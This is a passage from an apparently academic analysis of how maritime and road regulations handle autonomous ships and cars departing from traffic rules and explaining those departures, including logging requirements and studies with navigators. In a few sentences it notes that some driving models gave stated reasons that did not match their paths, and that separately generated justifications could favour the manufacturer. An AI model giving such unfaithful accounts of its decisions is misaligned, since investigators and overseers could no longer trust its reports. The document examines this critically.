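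The IMO text also does not mention rejected alternatives, although justifying a departure from the rules under Rule 2(b) of the COLREGs depends on one of them, the manoeuvre that the rules required. The Code does not specify whether "appropriate detail" includes these alternatives. An investigator could argue that it does, and a manufacturer could argue that the chosen manoeuvre and its inputs are enough.

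The 30-day minimum is adequate after a collision, because somebody will secure the data. It is less useful when the software departs from a rule and nobody is harmed. The company may delete that record after a month, but a regulator would need many such records to find out how often the software departs from a rule and whether it had good reason to.

### Leaving the plan, the limits or the rule

A ship can deviate from several things, and the duties in the IMO text differ for each:

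| What the ship leaves | What should happen | Reasons required |
|---|---|---|
| Its voyage plan | The system alerts the master when circumstances require it | The cause of an audible alert, on request |
| Its operational envelope, the limits within which it can operate safely | It enters a fallback state, a predefined state for such cases, and can notify crew and remote operators | The conditions for entering it, listed in advance |
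| An existing regulation, as a permanent feature of its design | The flag state reviews the deviation before approving the ship | A written justification based on risk assessment |
| A COLREGs rule, in one encounter | The ship acts in accordance with the COLREGs as a whole | None beyond the general logs |

An avoidance manoeuvre can depart from the voyage plan without breaking the COLREGs. For example, an autonomous stand-on ship that turns because the other vessel has plainly failed to act complies with Rule 17 but leaves its planned track. The master should receive an alert if circumstances make leaving the plan necessary.

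The cargo ship that reverses its engines to avoid hitting the people in the water departs from Rule 14 but stays on its planned track. Software that only compares the ship's position with its route would raise no deviation alert, even though the operator will have to meet the strict test of Rule 2(b) for this manoeuvre. The approaching coaster would presumably trigger a dangerous-target alarm, but that alarm would not necessarily indicate the departure from Rule 14.

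The Code also requires the master's approval before the navigation system uses a voyage plan or modifies it. Whether a brief avoidance turn counts as a modification is unclear. If it did, the system would have to wait for approval in every encounter, and the ships would pass closer the longer it waited. It is more sensible to read the Code as requiring approval for a new route but only an alert for a temporary detour. Paragraph 16.4.3 supports this, since it calls for timely decisions to change course or speed.

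If a stand-on ship's predefined fallback response to a sensor failure is to stop, it would breach Rule 17, which requires it to keep its speed. The Code gives autonomous ships no privilege over conventional ones, so having this response on an approved list of fallback states would not excuse the breach. Under the Code, the response should also avoid harm to people and other ships, so designers have to consider nearby traffic when they choose it.

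Under paragraph 16.4.3, an avoiding action should not create an intolerable risk to the autonomous ship, other ships or the marine environment. The list does not include people in the water. This omission is probably accidental, because other paragraphs require designers to minimise threats to human life. But a developer who used the list as a planner's complete set of constraints would leave out the reason for the cargo ship's departure from the rules.

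The Code requires the most detailed justification for permanent deviations. Anyone seeking approval for a ship must submit a "regulatory gap analysis" that lists its deviations from existing regulations and justifies the alternatives. The authorised deviations then go into a record attached to the ship's safety certificate. IMO's members did not extend the requirement for written justification to what the software does at sea.

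### Is a supervised ship still autonomous?

Friedman (2026), in *A new International Code of Safety for Maritime Autonomous Surface Ships*, argues that the Code's requirement for human oversight seems to contradict its definition of autonomy. The Code treats a function as autonomous if it works without human intervention, yet people must supervise it and be ready to take over. She doubts whether any function could be completely autonomous in practice. She writes that the Code acknowledges the difficulty in paragraph 8.7.2 but does not elaborate. She also finds it unclear whether a remote operations centre could run without people.

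Friedman worked from an advanced draft, and the adopted IMO text counters part of her argument. It defines processes or equipment as autonomous if they are designed to determine control actions without human intervention "under specified conditions", and an autonomous ship as one that can operate independently of people "to a varying degree". Software that chooses a turn by itself can therefore be autonomous even while an operator watches. Friedman also cites the requirement for minimum manning on board, but the adopted text allows remote operators to fill these posts.

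The industry also tends to describe autonomy as a matter of degree. In *MASS Momentum*, Kei (2026) calls it "a continuum that still relies on human involvement", on board or ashore. Kei is a vice president of ABS, a classification society, which is a private organisation that sets technical standards for ships and inspects them.

This removes the contradiction in the definitions but leaves a practical difficulty. Paragraph 8.7.2 says that operators should *always* be able and prepared to take over an autonomous function without risk to the outcome. One person watching six ships, as in Zhang and colleagues' concept, could hardly do that for all of them at once. The Code provides for centres that handle several ships, since it includes rules for sorting alerts by ship. It lists adding a second ship to a centre approved for one as an example of a change that may require a new review, but it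 sets no maximum number of ships per operator. The more ships an operator supervises, the more the ability to take over depends on how quickly the system can explain what is happening.

### How the EU AI Act reaches ships and cars

The EU AI Act of 2024 imposes its strictest duties on "high-risk" systems. Under Article 6(1), these include AI used as a safety component in certain products that need third-party approval. Marine equipment and motor vehicles are among those products, but Article 2(2) exempts them from most of the Act. The Act's requirements apply to them only through each sector's existing laws.

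According to the European Commission's *Union submission to the 111th session* (2026), Article 105 of the AI Act amends Directive 2014/90/EU, the EU law on marine equipment. The Commission must now take the Act's high-risk requirements into account when it adopts technical specifications and testing standards under that directive. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/1533* (2025) lists the current standards. A company that builds a radar with learned object recognition therefore has to meet the radar standard, and the AI Act affects the company only through the requirements that the Commission has written into that standard.

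Articles 107 and 109 of the Act as adopted in 2024 work the same way for road vehicles. They amend the EU regulations on vehicle approval and general vehicle safety so that the Commission must take the high-risk requirements into account when it writes detailed rules under those regulations.

Those requirements, in Articles 8 to 15, cover risk management, data quality, technical documentation, automatic logging, information for users, human oversight, accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity. Even if the Commission copied all of them into ship and vehicle law, an injured cyclist would not gain a right to be told why the car crossed the line. The Act's right to an explanation of individual decisions, in Article 86, applies to a separate list of uses, such as recruitment and credit scoring.

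The EU's member states and the Commission want IMO to fill the gap for ships. In a European Commission submission, they propose a recommendation on performance standards for AI in navigational and communication equipment, to be written in 2027 and 2028. They argue that IMO's framework for autonomous ships will not provide sufficient procedures for assessing the reliability, transparency or human oversight of such AI. They wrote this before IMO adopted the Code, and they were making a case for new work. Still, the adopted text supports their point about transparency, because paragraph 10.4 contains no test that an inspector could apply.

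The proposed standards would cover traceability, so that investigators can reconstruct key events, and would help crews understand and oversee the system. They would apply to equipment in which AI performs a safety function, such as radars, electronic charts and integrated bridge systems. Even if each device met its standard, the ship's behaviour might still be unexplained. For example, a radar could correctly report that its detection of a small boat was uncertain, but the planner could fail to account for that uncertainty.

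### What a classification society wants to see

Flag states often delegate surveys and certification to classification societies, so the societies' guidance will influence what developers document. Bureau Veritas' guidance note *Guidelines for Machine Learning Systems* (NI692, 2025) lists 18 documents for an assessment. Their contents include the intended operating conditions, a risk assessment, the origin of the training data, the design of the model and the plan for monitoring it in service.

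The note defines explainability as the degree to which people can understand a model's internal logic and decision-making. Transparency means making a system's development, operation and decisions accessible and understandable to everyone involved. Traceability is the ability to track and document all of the system's processing. These definitions are clearer than the Code's single paragraph, but they still make explainability a property of the model, so a developer could demonstrate it before approval without providing any way to explain a particular turn.

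Bureau Veritas also grades automation from A0, where people do everything, to A4. At A2 the operator must approve each decision. At A3 the system acts without approval but always informs the operator of its decisions and actions. At A4 it informs the operator only in an emergency. On a stand-on ship, an explanation at A2 can still change what the ship does, but at A3 it may reach the operator only as the ship turns. A4 is difficult to reconcile with paragraph 8.7 of the Code, since an operator who is told nothing until an emergency is unlikely to have had ample time to understand the situation.

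In one of the note's worked examples, a system for autonomous navigation under human supervision may operate only where visibility exceeds two nautical miles and its sensors supply at least 90% of their data. A regulator can check definite limits like these, but the example does not specify a speed for that visibility. At the visibility limit, a ship that relied on its cameras would have four minutes from first sight to collision at a closing speed of 30 knots, and eight minutes at 15 knots. Meeting the approved limit therefore does not by itself show that a ship's speed was safe under Rule 6.

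The note covers only machine learning, so it excludes a planner that adds up hand-written cost terms. It also excludes language models, and therefore any system that states its reasons in generated sentences. Nor does it cover the integration of a learned component into a larger system, which is where a camera's uncertain detection becomes a decision to turn. Other societies have their own schemes. The European Commission cites one that the Norwegian society DNV launched in 2025, and warns that without a common standard, certifiers may either refuse applications or approve equipment on inconsistent criteria.

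### The road to a binding code

IMO intends to make the Code mandatory. Under the timetable in IMO's *New international framework will regulate ships* (2026), states will first gain experience with the voluntary version. Work on the binding text will follow in 2028, with adoption by 1 July 2030 and entry into force on 1 January 2032. According to IMO's *Report of the Maritime Safety Committee on Its 111th Session*, several delegations considered this unrealistic and suggested 2036 for entry into force. The working group admitted that 2032 was ambitious but kept 2030 as its target for adoption.

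The trial period has no framework yet, because the working group ran out of time to discuss one in May. IMO's *112th session of the Maritime Safety Committee* (2026) lists the next meeting for 14 to 18 December 2026. The draft tasks for that meeting include a framework, a template for reports from states and specifications for a shared data repository. Japan has proposed a standard feedback form, and the industry association One Sea wants standardised data collection and strict deadlines.

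The Committee also postponed until the trial period its discussion of a Saudi Arabian proposal to include human–automation interaction in the Code. That discussion would be a good time to decide what an operator should be told about an individual manoeuvre. The reporting template may matter just as much, because if it has no field for departures from the COLREGs, IMO could draft the binding code without knowing how often autonomous ships departed from them or whether their operators could explain why.

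## What traffic law and vehicle approval rules demand on the road

When an autonomous car is waiting behind a stalled vehicle at a solid line, traffic law determines whether it may cross the line. Approval rules specify what the manufacturer must prove before the car goes into service and what the car must record, so they largely determine whether anyone can later find out why it crossed.

### When a driver may cross a solid line

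Britain's *Traffic Signs Regulations and General Directions 2016* forbid drivers to cross a double white line if the line nearer to them is solid, but they list exceptions. In each case the crossing must be both necessary and safe. These are the main ones for an automated vehicle:

| Permitted reason for crossing | What the vehicle's record would have to show |
|---|---|
| To pass a stationary vehicle | Why the system concluded that the vehicle was not about to move off |
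| To pass a bicycle moving at 10 mph (16 km/h) or less | The bicycle's measured speed, with its uncertainty |
| To avoid an accident | The predicted collision, and why braking in lane would not have prevented it |
| Circumstances outside the driver's control | The event that forced the car over the line |
| To obey a police officer's direction | The signal that the system recognised |

The stalled vehicle fits the first exception, and a cyclist riding at 15 km/h just fits the second. If the car's estimate of the cyclist's speed could be wrong by 2 km/h, the estimate is not enough to establish that the exception applies.

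A crossing that meets these conditions complies with the rules. Manas, Keser and Knoll (2025), in *Integrating Legal and Logical Specifications in Perception, Prediction, and Planning*, give crossing a line to avoid an obstacle as an example of choosing the "lesser evil" when rules conflict. In Britain, software that classed every such crossing as a justified violation would often report a violation where there was none.

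The wording of this exception varies by jurisdiction, so the same manoeuvre may need a different legal explanation elsewhere. Arizona's traffic code, for example, lets drivers go left of the centre of the road where an obstruction makes it necessary, but they must yield to oncoming vehicles close enough to be an immediate hazard.

Crossing into the opposite lane is safe only if any oncoming car is far enough away. In the earlier overtaking example, the car travels 48 metres during its roughly four seconds in the opposite lane, and an oncoming car at 50 km/h travels 60 metres in that time. If the two cars start 108 metres apart, they meet just as the first returns to its lane, so the first car needs a gap of more than 108 metres.

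*Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2022/1426* (2022), which contains the EU's approval rules for fully automated vehicles, gives figures for a related manoeuvre, turning across oncoming traffic. The oncoming driver should not normally have to brake, and should never have to brake harder than 3 m/s² after a reaction time of 1.5 seconds. With those figures, a driver at 50 km/h needs 53 metres to stop, which would raise the gap for the overtaking car to about 160 metres. The regulation's list of scenario parameters has no entry for passing an obstruction through the oncoming lane, so the manufacturer has to choose the margin. Anyone judging a crossing needs to know what margin the manufacturer chose.

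### Necessity, and the comparison with Rule 2(b)

If no exception applies, a driver can still plead necessity, but the defence is narrow. English courts recognise a form of it called duress of circumstances. In *R v Martin* (1989), a disqualified driver said he had driven only because his wife threatened to kill herself if he did not. The Court of Appeal held that the jury should have considered the defence. The defence requires that the driver acted because he reasonably feared death or serious injury, and that a sober person of reasonable firmness would have done the same.

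Germany's Regulatory Offences Act covers a wider range of dangers, including danger to property. The danger must be present and not otherwise avoidable, and the interest the driver protects must substantially outweigh the one the driver harms.

Neither defence would cover a car that crossed the line because its passengers had waited four minutes, since a delay is not a danger. They might cover a car that crossed it to avoid a child. In Britain, the driver would not need the defence for crossing the line, because avoiding an accident is already a listed exception.

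Traffic law therefore gives drivers no general licence to depart from its rules. Rule 2(b) of the COLREGs allows departure from any of the rules, but only if a strict test is met, and a navigator who meets it has complied with the COLREGs. A driver who relies on necessity has broken a rule and asks a court to excuse the breach. This makes the listed exceptions much more important than the general defence for developers of automated vehicles. Software can check a list, although words such as "safe" and "necessary" still require judgement.

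The English test is also hard to apply to software because software does not feel fear. A court could replace it with a test of what the system had detected and predicted.

A compelling reason for breaking a traffic rule may not be accepted in every country. *A Survey of Reasoning in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) cites yielding to an ambulance as a case where a car may have to break ordinary traffic law briefly. German law requires road users to clear the way immediately for an ambulance using its blue light and siren. Under Britain's *Highway Code*, drivers should let the ambulance pass while still obeying all traffic signs. A car that edged through a red light for an ambulance could give the same true explanation in both countries, but it would be a much weaker justification in Britain.

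### Speed limits and safe speed

Unlike the COLREGs, traffic law usually sets a numerical speed limit, but a driver under the limit can still be going too fast. California's basic speed law forbids driving faster than is reasonable for the weather, visibility, traffic and road. The 1968 Vienna Convention on Road Traffic, which the Swiss Institute of Comparative Law (ISDC, 2022) describes as one of the two main international treaties on the subject, requires drivers to be able to stop within the distance they can see ahead and short of any foreseeable obstruction. On roads so narrow that oncoming vehicles could be in danger, German law requires drivers to be able to stop within half the distance they can see.

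The European Commission's regulation assumes that an ordinary automated vehicle starts emergency braking after 0.1 seconds and takes another 0.3 seconds to reach a deceleration of 6 m/s². From 50 km/h, such a car stops in just under 20 metres. If a bend limits its view to 20 metres, 50 km/h is barely acceptable on a wide road. On a narrow German road, it would have to stop within 10 metres, so it could drive at no more than about 34 km/h. If rain halved its braking on the wide road, the maximum would be about 37 km/h. The speed limit is the same in all three cases, so an explanation of the car's speed has to include the range of its view and the deceleration used to calculate its stopping distance.

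The Commission's regulation requires automated vehicles to drive at safe speeds and respect speed limits, but it does not require them to record the sight distance or the braking assumption. An amendment on automated valet parking, the European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/481* (2026), requires the manufacturer to specify the safety distance, the matching maximum speed and the "smallest relevant object", meaning the smallest vulnerable road user that the system can detect and react to. A ship's operator would need to state the same kind of assumption about undetected hazards under Rule 6 of the COLREGs. For road vehicles, the EU requires it only in car parks, at no more than 30 km/h.

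### The UN rules of 2026

In June 2026, the vehicle standards forum of the UN Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE) adopted two texts that UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems. There are two because countries belong to two treaties. UN Regulation No. 185 is for countries that approve vehicles before sale, as EU members do. Global Technical Regulation No. 26 also suits countries where manufacturers certify their own vehicles, such as the United States.

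Regulation No. 185 is not yet in force. In a notice dated 30 July 2026, the United Nations (2026) gave the treaty's members six months to object. Unless more than a fifth of them do, the regulation will take effect at the end of January 2027. The global regulation applies only in countries that choose to write it into national law.

The UN Regulation and the Global Technical Regulation (GTR) on automated driving systems both centre on a safety case, a structured set of claims, arguments and evidence that the vehicle is free from unreasonable risk. According to Inside Global Tech's *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the system must comply with traffic laws, and the manufacturer must show an approval authority or a designated assessor that it is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.

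Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026), a law firm's analysis of the draft global text, notes that the text sets no numerical performance requirements. In session reports in GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026), the Japanese co-chair of the drafting group makes the same point, saying that the rules rely more on the safety case, the company's safety management and monitoring in service than on pass/fail tests. The manufacturer therefore has to justify its belief that the system as a whole is safe. A good safety case could explain when the car will cross a solid line, but it would not explain why a particular car crossed one on a particular occasion.

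The draft that Sidley describes requires a data storage system for single events. Manufacturers must supply its output in standard formats, with information for interpreting it. This helps an investigator read the entries, but the reason for a decision will be missing if the system never stored it.

GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists a May proposal to record images from seven seconds before an event to seven seconds after it. If the car hit an oncoming vehicle at the end of its four seconds in the opposite lane, the images would cover less than three seconds of its wait behind the cyclist. But the case for crossing may depend on how long the car had waited and what its sensors detected in that time.

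The drafters planned to submit a guidance document in September 2026 on how to interpret the requirements and what evidence to provide. They also expect at least two rounds of amendments, with final drafts due by January 2029. The guidance would be a good place to say that a safety case should cover planned departures from traffic rules.

### What the EU rules record about a line crossing

The European Commission's regulation already applies to driverless shuttles, robotaxis and delivery vehicles in predefined areas, to vehicles on fixed routes between hubs, and to automated valet parking. The manufacturer gives the approval authority documentation on the system's design and safety concept, which the authority verifies through spot checks and tests.

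The regulation requires the system to comply with the traffic rules of the country where it operates. It gives no general permission to depart from them, but the system must give the highest priority to protecting human life and must brake for or steer around an obstacle that appears suddenly. If a risk to life is unavoidable, the system may not weigh people by their personal characteristics or put people inside the vehicle ahead of those outside. If a car swerved towards a cyclist to spare its passengers, a faithful explanation could therefore amount to an admission of a breach.

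A table in an annex gives examples of suitable responses. In these examples, the car slows down and stops for a stopped vehicle ahead, and it yields to a cyclist in the lane and follows. It moves out of its lane only when an oncoming vehicle strays into it. The table is only illustrative, but it offers no guidance to a manufacturer that wants its car to pass a stalled vehicle.

The logging rules come closer to requiring reasons for individual decisions than anything in the international code for autonomous ships. The vehicle must record the start and end of an "intentional lane crossing", with the date, time, position, software version and "Reason for the occurrence, as appropriate". However, it must store these crossing entries only if they fall within the 30 seconds before an emergency manoeuvre, a collision, an aborted lane change or a trigger of the crash recorder. The regulation therefore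 does not require a car to keep a record of crossing a solid line without good reason if none of these events follows within that time.

The regulation does not define a sufficient reason either, so "obstacle ahead" might be enough, even though it does not mention the option of waiting. Each timestamp may also be wrong by a second. If the errors in the start and end times were independent, a crossing recorded as four seconds could have lasted anywhere from two to six. An oncoming car at 50 km/h covers 28 metres in two seconds and 83 metres in six.

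A crossing is better documented when a person approves it. The regulation allows a remote operator to confirm a manoeuvre that the system proposes while the vehicle is at a standstill. The vehicle must log both its request and the operator's reply, and the 30-second condition does not apply to these entries.

Germany handles departures from the rules mainly through human approval. Under the Road Traffic Act, as amended in 2021, an autonomous vehicle that could continue only by breaking traffic law must put itself into a safe state, usually by stopping. It then proposes a manoeuvre to a human "technical supervisor" and supplies data for assessing the situation. The supervisor may approve the manoeuvre only if the data are sufficient for that assessment and the manoeuvre would not endanger traffic.

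Of the road rules discussed here, this one ties an explanation most directly to a departure from traffic rules. It suits the case of the stalled vehicle well, because the supervisor receives the explanation in time to refuse, while the car is still waiting, but it cannot help with a sudden swerve. The Act also lets developers decide how to present the data, and a supervisor who sees only a camera image and an "approve" button may not have much to assess.

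EU data protection law may offer another route to an explanation. Omeiza and colleagues argue that its "right to explanation" should extend to automated vehicles because they collect sensitive data such as passengers' journeys. That argument works better for decisions about a passenger's data than for a manoeuvre. The injured cyclist would have to show that the decision to pull out concerned the cyclist and was based on personal data, and was not just a choice of path around an obstacle.

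### Britain's Automated Vehicles Act

In a 2022 joint report, the Law Commission of England and Wales and the Scottish Law Commission compared three possible safety standards for automated vehicles: as safe as a competent and careful driver, as safe as a driver who does not cause an accident through their own fault, or safer than the average driver. Some of the people they consulted thought all three were too low.

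The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 follows the first option. It requires the government to write a statement of safety principles aimed at making automated vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers. To be authorised, a vehicle must be able to drive itself "safely and legally". The Act defines "legally" as having an acceptably low risk of committing a traffic infraction. This standard applies to the vehicle's overall behaviour, so an authorised car may occasionally break a rule. But counting infractions still requires knowing the reasons for a manoeuvre, because crossing a solid line is an infraction only if no exception applied.

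While an authorised vehicle drives itself, the person in the driving seat is immune from prosecution for most driving offences, so there may be no defendant to plead necessity. The company behind the vehicle is responsible for how it drives and answers to the regulator, which can demand information and impose fines. Withholding safety information or giving false information can be a crime. Separate inspectors investigate incidents to find out what went wrong, without assigning blame. These strong powers can obtain information that a company holds, but they do not guarantee that the vehicle stored its reasons.

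In August 2022, before Parliament passed the Act, the Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, raised this problem in *Responsible Innovation in Self-Driving Vehicles*. It considered explainability necessary for accountability and wanted companies to be able to explain their vehicles' safety-relevant decisions, particularly after an incident. Parliament adopted duties to share information but did not make explainability a condition of authorisation. The government could still adopt the advice in the safety principles or the detailed regulations. In June 2025 it said it planned to have the Act fully in operation in the second half of 2027.

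### Crash reports and police notices in the United States

US manufacturers certify that their own vehicles meet federal standards and do not need prior approval. According to the law firm Sidley, no federal regulation specifically covered automated driving systems as of March 2026. The SELF DRIVE Act, a bill introduced that February, would expand the powers of the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) and replace the differing state rules with a federal framework. NHTSA sought public comment on the draft UN text in its *Notice and Request for Comment* (2026), partly to inform possible domestic rules. Sidley is almost certain that the United States will not copy the text into its own law, but expects it to influence what regulators accept as evidence of safety.

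For now, the main federal duty to report individual events comes from a standing order that NHTSA first issued in 2021. Companies must report what happened in certain crashes that involve automated driving systems. Under the order, they do not have to report that a vehicle crossed a solid line without incident.

Police in California could not ticket a car without a driver. To address this, Assembly Bill 1777, passed in 2024, allows officers from July 2026 to issue a "notice of autonomous vehicle noncompliance" to the manufacturer when a car appears to break a traffic law while driving itself. The manufacturer must report the notice to the state's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) within 72 hours.

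A notice can draw attention to a departure that harmed nobody, which the EU's logging rules could miss. But an officer has to be there to see the car, and the notice records an alleged violation without the reasons for it. The DMV would learn much more if it asked every manufacturer that received a notice which exception the car had relied on and what the car would have done otherwise.

### IEEE 7001

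In 2021, Omeiza and colleagues found no standard for explainability in autonomous driving. IEEE 7001 partly fills this gap, though it covers all kinds of autonomous systems. It is voluntary unless a regulator or customer requires it.

The standard applies a scale of 0 to 5 to each audience. For users, the lower levels call for written information and training material. At level 3, a user can ask the system why it has just done something and get a brief, immediate answer. At level 4, the user can also ask what it would do in a given situation, and at level 5 the system explains itself continuously and adapts to the user's needs. A developer can use the scale to specify the levels a new system should reach, and an assessor can use it to grade a finished one.

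This scale is more precise than "transparent and explainable" in the code for autonomous ships, because an assessor can check whether the function is there. It also grades each audience separately, so one vehicle can get a high grade for accident investigators and a zero for bystanders. The grades do not measure whether people understand the explanations or make better decisions with them. Nor do they show that a manoeuvre was lawful, since a car could reach level 3 by promptly and accurately reporting that it had crossed the line to save time.

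### Would measured safety be enough for approval?

Regulators could drop explanations from some of these rules if they measured how safely the vehicles drive. Examiners license human drivers by testing their knowledge of the rules and their driving, without asking how their brains judge a gap in traffic. If a neural network causes fewer deaths than human drivers, more people would die if regulators refused to approve it because nobody can explain its choices. An explanation can also mislead a regulator, as shown by the driving models whose stated reasons did not match their paths.

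In 2025, China presented the UN working group with its method for testing whether vehicles comply with traffic rules. The method uses 398 criteria across 12 core driving tasks, in simulation, on closed sites and on real roads. Regulators can compare the results between vehicles and over time, which is much harder to do with explanations.

Regulators have to decide before good measurements of rare harm exist. The European Commission's regulation suggests an indicative target of one death per ten million hours of operation. To show with 95% confidence that a system meets it, a company would need about 30 million hours without a death. The EU's small-series scheme, which still covers everything except valet parking, allows 1,500 registrations of a vehicle type per year. A fleet of that size, running 16 hours a day, would take almost three and a half years to accumulate those hours. Tests and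 simulations can supply some of the missing evidence, but someone then has to argue that they represent real traffic. *Operationalization of Scenario-Based Safety Assessment of Automated Driving Systems* (2025) similarly concludes that test results need a convincing argument to accompany them when a requirement is broad, such as avoiding foreseeable collisions.

Measuring safety also doesn't determine how safe a vehicle must be. In comments on the draft EU rules, the European Transport Safety Council (ETSC) objected to letting manufacturers define their own acceptance criteria. It wanted regulators to set the required level of safety and manufacturers to show that they met it. Nolte, Brettin and colleagues (2025) describe two ways to make approval law more concrete. The law can list metrics that manufacturers must deliver, or define "safety" and "risk" more clearly. Without a clear definition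 of risk, a safety target could reward a company for protecting its passengers at the expense of cyclists.

One objection, based on accountability, is that an average does not explain a particular decision. Omeiza and colleagues draw on the political scientist Richard Mulgan, who holds that being accountable involves explaining one's actions to someone who can demand answers and redress. A cyclist injured by a car from the safest fleet in the country is still owed an explanation of what that car did. Two fleets could also have the same crash rate even if one crosses solid lines only when the opposite lane is clear and the other does so whenever its penalty for delay grows large enough. The second fleet may have matched the first only because it has been lucky with the traffic so far.

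In *Towards Safe, Explainable, and Regulated Autonomous Driving*, Atakishiyev, Salameh and colleagues (2021) use an imagined crash to argue for recorded explanations. An automated car and a human driver collide while both are turning left at a junction without traffic signals. The car has stored its action, a justification for it and an estimate of the remaining risk. Atakishiyev and colleagues expect this record to help investigators decide who was at fault, but it would do so only if the justification reflects how the system actually made the decision. If the system generated the justification separately, investigators could be worse off than with the raw data, because the account would favour the car's maker and the other driver would have no comparable log.

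Approval of a vehicle for service should depend mainly on its measured safety, because good explanations do not make up for frequent crashes. The manufacturer should also have to explain its policy on departing from traffic rules, because test results alone do not reveal it, and show that the vehicle can record its reasons for each departure. Approval is the best time to require this, because if the vehicle did not record an option it rejected, such as waiting, nobody can add it to the log after a crash.

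## What mariners and driving experts say they need to be told

The COLREGs and the code for autonomous ships leave developers to decide what speed is safe and what an operator sees on the screen. To fill these gaps, researchers have asked navigators how they judge speed and what they would want to know from software that proposes a turn. For road vehicles, one team asked experts which reasons should guide a car's manoeuvres. The groups are small, from 7 to 66 people.

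### Safe speed as navigators practise it

Dreyer (2023), in *Safe Vessel Operations*, interviewed two fast-ferry captains and six maritime pilots in Norway for one to two hours each. Seven of the eight had at least 21 years' experience at sea. They described a safe speed as one at which they feel in control of the ship and the situation around it. Some began with the legal idea that a ship must be able to stop before it gets into danger, then changed their answer when they thought about what they do in practice. The quotations in the study are composites that Dreyer wrote to capture the interviewees' views, so they do not show how many people held each view.

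Being in control covers Rule 6's requirement for effective avoiding action better than its requirement to be able to stop in time. The pilots preferred a U-turn to stopping when they met danger, and they called water "open" if the ship had room for one. For most ships under 140 metres, that meant half a nautical mile of water around them. The navigators also treated the rule's individual factors differently from what its wording suggests:

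| Factor in Rule 6 | How the navigators treat it |
|---|---|
| Visibility | Good above one nautical mile. Below half a mile they consider slowing down, but not in open water without traffic |
| Traffic density | They slow down early to avoid meeting several ships at once |
| Background light | It affects their speed only if they are already uneasy, since radar and AIS make up for it |
| Wind, sea and current | Strong wind calls for more speed. High waves call for less, to protect the ship. Current makes them more alert but does not change their speed |
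| Nearby hazards | Ferry captains pass rocks five metres away at full speed |
| Depth of water | They slow down only to avoid touching the bottom |
| Small vessels that radar may miss | On a dark night with a gale, they do not expect any to be out |

The navigators would not rank these factors, because the importance of each depends on the others. They also said that slower is not always safer. Suppose the wind pushes a ship 200 metres long and 30 metres wide sideways at one knot. At 10 knots, the ship has to point about 6 degrees into the wind to stay on track, and takes up about 50 metres of the channel's width. At 5 knots, the angle is nearly 12 degrees and the ship takes up almost 70 metres. Some Norwegian ports have a 5-knot limit that the navigators consider unsafe for many vessels.

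The navigators' confidence in fog comes from radar. They thought 900 metres of visibility was fine for a ship 100 metres long, but two ships closing at 30 knots cover that distance in 58 seconds, so they can hardly be relying on their eyes to avoid a collision. Their practice would therefore not justify the same speed for an autonomous ship that depends on cameras. Even for a ship with good radar, justifying the speed would require evidence that the radar was reliable at the time. The navigators said that wet snow, for example, can cause false echoes that make the radar picture untrustworthy.

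A common habit can still be a poor precaution under Rule 2(a). If a ship hit a small boat in a gale, a court might not excuse the crew for assuming that none would be out. Some habits also have commercial causes. Interviewees from passenger ferries said they felt pressure to keep to the timetable and slowed down only a couple of times a year. Software that learned safe speed from recorded voyages would learn from speeds influenced by that pressure.

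Dreyer argues that developers must take into account what navigators do in practice, because crews on other ships will expect it. This is a good reason to study navigators' habits, but not every habit justifies a decision. The interviews also suggest that a list of Rule 6 factors with a value beside each would not satisfy an experienced pilot, who would want to know how the factors combined and how much control the ship had left.

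### What an officer wants before accepting a turn

Madsen, Brandsæter and Aarset (2023), in *Decision Transparency for Enhanced Human-Machine Collaboration for Autonomous Ships*, put seven final-year deck officer students in a bridge simulator. They told the students they were in a remote operations centre, in charge of eight ships. When the system flagged a ship, the student went to its bridge and had at least 60 seconds before the ship needed to manoeuvre. A chart display showed the proposed route as a dotted line without giving reasons. The student could follow the route or choose another manoeuvre. In four of the eight scenarios, the proposed route avoided a collision but was not the best one available.

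The students said they could usually work out the reason for a route from the traffic and the COLREGs, but five of them found this much harder when the system had to deal with more than one ship. In one scenario, two ships approached from starboard. The route passed behind the first ship and then turned to port to leave more room for the second, but the dotted line marking it seemed to show a turn to port that would pass ahead of both. The line did not show where the other ships would be as the students' own ship followed it.

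All seven students asked for a trial function to fast-forward the situation and see the outcome. One proposal was an animation with the suggested manoeuvre in one window and no action in the other. Four students wanted to know which COLREGs rules the system had applied and why it classified the manoeuvre as correct. Three wanted it to mark the ships it had taken into account, and two wanted several options in order of priority. On a scale from 0 to 100, the seven students rated the importance of understanding the system's reasoning at 87 on average, but their own understanding of how it built its picture of the situation at 40. All of them wanted to be told more about how it built that picture.

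The two-window animation is a contrastive explanation in which the alternative is to do nothing. Jose and colleagues have since developed a way to generate contrastive explanations automatically, which four officers assessed. For the stand-on ship, the second window would show why the system will no longer wait. But the animation's accuracy would depend on how well the software predicts what the other ship will do.

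Madsen and Kim (2024), in *A state-of-the-art review of AI decision transparency for autonomous shipping*, add that alternative decisions should be easy to carry out. For example, an operator who has 60 seconds left to act and prefers the second option listed needs a button that executes it more than an explanation of its merits.

The display that van de Merwe and colleagues designed provides some of what the students asked for. Its first layer shows the planned manoeuvre. The second uses red for the ship on a collision course and orange for another ship that affects the manoeuvre, with codes for the type of encounter and vessel. A ring around the autonomous ship shows where it has room to manoeuvre, and tables list details of the other ships and the variables used to choose a safe speed. The third layer labels every ship detected and shows sensor status. None of the layers, as described,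 shows a manoeuvre that the system rejected. Two licensed navigators reviewed the design by thinking aloud through five situations, which is enough to find confusing symbols but not to establish what navigators in general want.

Madsen, Brandsæter and colleagues (2025), in *Improving decision transparency in autonomous maritime collision avoidance*, also used a human-centred design process to develop transparency layers made up of labels, diagrams and simulations. They tested these layers in a simulator with nautical students and licensed navigators. Madsen (2024), in *Human Centred Design in Autonomous Collision Avoidance*, gives an example in which the layers follow Endsley's three levels of situation awareness. On the stand-on ship, a first-level layer might mark the other vessel, a second-level layer might label it as failing to give way, and a third-level layer might simulate both ships'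 future tracks.

Participants in the 2025 study preferred the layers that supported the third level, projection. Madsen also lists the system's projection as the most important element, and the students unanimously asked for a trial function. The importance of projection is the most consistent finding from the design studies. It suggests that officers care more about where a manoeuvre leads than about how the software chose it.

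### Trust in an assistant that was never wrong

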